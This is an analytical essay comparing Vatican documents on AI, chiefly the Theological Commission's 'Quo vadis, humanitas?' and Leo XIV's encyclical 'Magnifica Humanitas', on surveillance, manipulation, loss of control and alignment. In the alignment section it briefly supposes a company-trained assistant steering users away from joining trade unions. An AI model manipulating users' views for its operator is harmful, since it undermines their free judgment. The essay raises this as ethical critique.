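"Quo vadis, humanitas?" warns that people may lose control of what they build, and that those who control technology may gain control over everyone else. Popes have made versions of both warnings for more than half a century, though news agencies treated them as new. Vatican texts often put the two side by side, but they need different remedies, because a government could have full control of a surveillance system and still use it to watch every citizen.

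### Earlier popes on technology and power

The International Theological Commission reviews papal teaching on technology in paragraphs 25 to 30. On loss of control, it quotes John Paul II's first encyclical, *Redemptor hominis* (1979), which says that humanity seems "under threat from what it produces" (para. 27), meaning the work of human hands and, even more, of the human intellect. Paul VI had told the UN's food agency in 1970 that scientific progress without moral progress would eventually turn against humanity. Benedict XVI later worried that people absorbed in how to do things would stop asking why they do them (para. 28).

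Pope Francis connected the two warnings in his encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015) through the idea of a "technocratic paradigm". Leo XIV defines this as the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions (*Magnifica Humanitas*, para. 92). For example, a care home might count how many residents each nurse washes in an hour. The figure helps managers plan shifts, but if they judge everything by it, a nurse who sits with a frightened resident looks lazy, even though nobody decided that comforting residents was worthless.

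Francis believed this way of thinking left people "naked and exposed" before their own growing power, because they had no ethics or culture strong enough to limit it (para. 29 of the Commission's text). He also wrote that modern technology gives those with the knowledge and money to use it an impressive dominance over the rest of humanity. The Commission applies Francis's criticism to human behaviour in paragraph 39, where it complains that human action becomes material to analyse and shape.

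There is reason for some caution about these warnings, because Paul VI and John Paul II gave similar ones before most people had seen a computer. A reader may fairly ask what AI adds.

### The note of January 2025

*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, says that AI can make some choices autonomously and find solutions its programmers did not foresee, which raises questions about responsibility and safety (para. 3). It also mentions people who fear that AGI could one day "eclipse the human person" (para. 9), but does not endorse their view.

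"Antiqua et nova", a note issued by two Vatican departments, discusses control over people in more detail than the Commission does. In its passage on privacy and surveillance (paras 90–94), it says that AI can infer a good deal about how people think and behave from very little data. It accepts that AI has legitimate uses, but rejects surveillance that exploits people, restricts their freedom or benefits a few at the expense of the many. It calls for regulators to watch for abuses and objects to "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or history.

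The note distinguishes AI systems that produce falsehoods by accident from people who use AI to deceive, for instance with faked videos. It calls for regulation and asks everyone to check what they share (paras 85–89). It also warns that a few companies control the main AI applications and could use them to direct public opinion for their own benefit (para. 53).

The Commission cites *Antiqua et nova* repeatedly but keeps little of this detail. "Social control" in paragraph 39 could cover both a hospital that uses cameras to notice when patients fall and a ministry that uses them to identify protesters. *Antiqua et nova* gives a reason to accept the hospital's use and reject the ministry's. The Commission's main addition is the claim that whole economic, political, social and military processes may become ungovernable.

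### Leo's message on voices and faces

Leo XIV's message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications is dated 24 January 2026. The theologians had already voted on "Quo vadis, humanitas?" by then, so they could not have drawn on the message.

Leo warns that AI systems that imitate human faces, voices and friendship interfere with public information and human relationships. Algorithms that try to hold people's attention reward quick emotion over slower thought, which he connects with polarisation. He also worries that chatbots that are always available and excessively affectionate can influence people's feelings without their noticing. He asks for clear labels on AI-generated content, and for responsibility, cooperation and education.

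The point about chatbots goes further than the Commission, which described lonely people looking online for approval from other people. If Giulia, the student in the earlier example, can get approval from a chatbot every evening, the company behind it has a more direct influence on her than any stranger who likes her posts. Leo XIV returns to this in his encyclical, where he says the main danger is that people may gradually lose the desire for real relationships (para. 100). He thinks this matters more than mistaking the machine for a person.

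### How the encyclical uses the Commission's text

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. As an encyclical, it carries much more authority than anything the Commission can publish.

Leo XIV cites "Quo vadis, humanitas?" in note 123, in paragraph 97 of the third chapter. He explains there that he will not treat AI comprehensively because "authoritative contributions already exist", including some from within the Church. The note also lists *Antiqua et nova*, three texts by Francis and Leo's own January message. It dates "Quo vadis, humanitas?" to 9 February 2026, when Cardinal Fernández authorised it, rather than 4 March, when it appeared.

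Leo also borrows a sentence from the Commission's third paragraph, about living with both human greatness and human limitation (para. 118). He does not quote paragraph 39, so the citation gives the Commission's work some recognition without turning its claims about social control into papal teaching. His own claims on the subject differ from the Commission's in several ways.

### Surveillance and manipulation in the encyclical

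Leo uses the term "social control" in paragraph 171 of his encyclical, in the same sense as the Commission's paragraph 39. But he calls it a "risk", while the Commission says it is increasing. News headlines about the Commission's document said that AI "could lead to" social control, which is closer to the encyclical's claim than to the Commission's.

Despite this caution, he explains better how such control works. He describes the power that comes from collecting data on people's movements and purchases, but also control through "the architecture of visibility". People who run a platform can shape opinion by deciding what to amplify, hide, reward or penalise, and users respond by conforming and censoring themselves. For instance, if Giulia noticed that her holiday photographs reached 500 people and her complaints about the mayor reached ten, she would probably stop complaining, even though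 nobody had deleted her posts.

This part of the warning describes an existing practice, since Chinese platforms already reduce the reach of unwelcome posts. Its effect is harder to measure because, if Giulia stays silent, a researcher has to work out whether she feared the mayor, disliked being ignored or lost interest.

Leo XIV says that disinformation existed before AI but that AI powerfully amplifies it (para. 132). He says digital services often exploit people's vulnerabilities to capture their time, and he holds those who finance such services morally responsible along with those who design them (para. 170). He also thinks people with great technological and economic resources can influence what others believe about the family, the meaning of life and even God (para. 133). He offers no figures for these claims, and in the experiments on social media feeds and persuasive chatbots, the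 effects varied greatly with the method.

Some of his examples have no counterpart in the Commission's warnings. Quoting *Antiqua et nova*, he says that AI can subject workers to automated surveillance (para. 150). He also describes a new colonialism that extracts data, especially health data, from poor regions (para. 178). For example, a foreign company might give free software to a country's clinics, keep the patients' records and use them to decide which districts are worth supplying with a new drug, leaving some of those same patients without treatment.

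Leo traces these problems to a "technocratic and post-humanist mentality" that treats a person as an object to manipulate or a resource to optimise (para. 172). He thereby connects the warning about control with the criticism of posthumanism, two subjects the Commission left largely separate. The connection is only partly convincing, because institutions can cause these problems without holding any theory about the future of the species. A bank can overcharge Paolo, the hypothetical borrower, because it wants the money, and a police force can watch protesters because its superiors fear them.

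### Losing control of AI

In the encyclical's chapters on AI, Leo XIV does not discuss AGI, quantum processors or the "vicious circle" in which people ask AI to repair the damage AI has done. He warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date (para. 98), which may be why he avoids predictions. As a result, he says less than the Commission about future systems that people cannot control, but he also makes fewer technical claims that could turn out to be wrong.

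Leo gives a better account than the Commission of why present systems are hard to control. He writes that developers "cultivate" AI more than they build it, because they create a framework in which its intelligence grows and do not design every detail (para. 98). Even developers have a limited understanding of how it works. The Commission had put more emphasis on secrecy, but Leo's explanation fits the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 better.

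Leo also improves on the Commission's remark about accelerating processes by saying that technology often develops faster than the awareness, rules and institutions needed to govern its effects (para. 106). On this account, a process can become ungovernable simply because a parliament needs three years to pass a law about a product that changes every three months. Leo therefore proposes a remedy the Commission never mentions, adopting AI more slowly where necessary. He wants a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating" (para. 107).

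Leo's passages on war give an example of a process that could escape control. AI-assisted cyberattacks can destabilise a country, and it is often unclear who carried them out, which makes a mistaken or excessive response more likely (Leo XIV, para. 225). If a cyberattack shut down a country's power stations, its government might retaliate against a hostile neighbour before investigators discovered that a criminal gang was responsible. Leo wants diplomats to negotiate shared rules for such technologies.

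The most original passage on control concerns alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. Leo XIV argues that making AI more moral does not solve the problem when only a few people decide what counts as moral, because those who control AI would then impose their own views on everyone who uses it (para. 107). He still considers it important to instill values in AI (para. 198).

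For example, a company that sincerely believed trade unions harm workers could train its assistant to talk people out of joining one. The assistant would do exactly what the company wanted, but its users would be under more influence than before. Better control over AI can therefore increase the danger of control over people, and the Commission's text gives no hint of this. Leo's proposed remedy is open debate about the values built into AI, which would help only if people outside the company could find out what those values were and get them changed.

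### Who should act

The two texts differ most in what they ask people to do. The Commission mostly describes dangers, while Leo often names a remedy.

| Subject | "Quo vadis, humanitas?" | *Magnifica Humanitas* |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains control over people | Those with "power or market objectives" (para. 39) | Chiefly large companies with data, platforms and computing power (paras 95, 108) |
| Automated decisions | "Serious doubts" (para. 40) | Decisions that people can understand and challenge, and somebody who answers for errors (paras 105, 164) |
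| Secret algorithms | A remark that public authorities have not seen some of them (para. 36) | Public rules for more transparency in how platforms select content (para. 137) |
| Ownership of data | No proposal | Regulation, and management of data as a shared good (para. 108) |
| Children online | No proposal | Age limits and legal accountability for service providers (para. 142) |
| Speed | Processes that risk becoming ungovernable (para. 39) | Slower adoption at times, strong laws and independent oversight (para. 106) |
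| War | Doubts about automated attacks (para. 40) | Human control over lethal force, and an international framework (para. 200) |

Leo XIV also gives tasks to people who hold no public office. He asks developers to be transparent and to consider the communities their systems affect (para. 111), and he wants communities to take part in oversight instead of merely receiving decisions made elsewhere (para. 108). He says citizens should cultivate moderation and a sense of truth (para. 181). He keeps the Commission's emphasis on relationships in passages on families, schools and care, but says that parents can hardly resist the platforms by themselves and need help from legislators (para. 142).

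Leo wants credit decisions to be understandable, but he also says that nobody fully understands how current AI systems work. A bank might therefore be unable to explain Paolo's score. It could still let him appeal to an employee who would ignore the score, look at his income and debts, and give him reasons for the decision. So a right to challenge a decision looks more practical than a right to understand the system, at least for now.

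His proposal on data has a similar difficulty. If a city pooled its residents' bank, travel and health records as a shared good, small companies and public researchers could use information that only a few large firms hold today, but the police might also find it much easier to track people. Leo asks for limits on intrusive technology (para. 171) and wants individuals to decide who uses their data (para. 178). But if most people refused to share their data, there would be little to pool. He does not say how to balance these aims.

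### Statements and institutions after the encyclical

The Vatican set up an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a joint body of several departments, on 16 May 2026, the day after Leo signed the encyclical. It first met on 17 June, according to Zazoom's *Vaticano prima riunione della Commissione Interdicasteriale sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), which republished a Vatican News report. Its only connection with the group of theologians that wrote "Quo vadis, humanitas?" is that both serve the same pope.

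Progress has been slow. In December, Cardinal Michael Czerny said the new commission was only just getting started, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). The commission is preparing guidelines for the Holy See and for dioceses. These could matter to a Catholic school that wants to monitor its pupils' messages or a diocese that uses AI to sort job applications, but they would not bind Paolo's bank.

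The Vatican has looked to international cooperation for rules with a wider reach. In July, the Holy See again stressed the importance of such cooperation on AI, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports that on 30 October, Leo told AI researchers and experts at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* probably describes the same speech.

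The encyclical calls for an international framework and shared rules, and Leo XIV considers the United Nations essential but in need of profound reform (para. 226). In the later statement, five months after the encyclical's release, he was still asking which institutions could do this work. In March, the Commission had also wanted stronger international institutions but had not said who should decide on the common good.

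Leo spoke about AI again on 2 December, to participants in a summit of Nobel peace laureates that also covered nuclear weapons and the climate. He encouraged them to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. The description of the meeting in OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026) includes a much starker warning, that some experts see "up to a 20% risk that AI could destroy humanity". Such a figure depends heavily on which experts one asks. Neither the Commission nor Leo's encyclical quantifies any danger from AI.

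### Judgements of the encyclical

A favourable essay on the website Catholic Outlook calls *Magnifica Humanitas* "a qualitative leap" beyond what earlier popes taught. John Paul II spoke about the media, Benedict XVI about the "digital continent" and Francis about the technocratic paradigm, but Leo uses AI to rethink all the principles of Catholic social teaching. Paragraph 109 supports this view, as Leo draws a consequence from each principle. The common good, for example, requires people to name the new monopolies of AI, and solidarity requires them to recognise the badly paid workers who label its data.

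*Antiqua et nova* had already dealt with surveillance, disinformation and corporate power, and Leo cites it on accountability and on whether technology is neutral, so "leap" still slightly overstates the change. His clearest advance is in the range of remedies he proposes and the authority with which he proposes them.

Other commentators have focused more on whom Leo was addressing. According to Wikipedia's article on the encyclical, the BBC called it a "stark and direct message" to people in power, and David Streitfeld of The New York Times contrasted it with Silicon Valley's habit of talking about AI in nearly religious terms. John Grosso, of the Catholic website Where Peter Is, read its quotation from *The Lord of the Rings* as a criticism of the investor Peter Thiel. In the passage, a character says that nobody has to master all the tides of the world (Leo XIV, para. 213). Grosso's reading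 has some basis, since Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company whose name comes from the same novel. But Leo does not mention Thiel there, and the paragraph is about small acts of fidelity in ordinary life.

A more serious criticism is that Leo XIV expects governments to restrain private companies, but in China the state directs much of the surveillance and censorship. A government like that could accept most of the encyclical's demands on companies, including stricter regulation and public control of data, and gain power as a result.

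Leo is aware of this. He says institutions should protect "without taking over" (para. 181), and his call for legal recourse and proportionate limits on intrusive technology applies to the police as much as to a bank. But a protester identified by a camera needs a court willing to rule against the police, which regulating technology companies does not provide.
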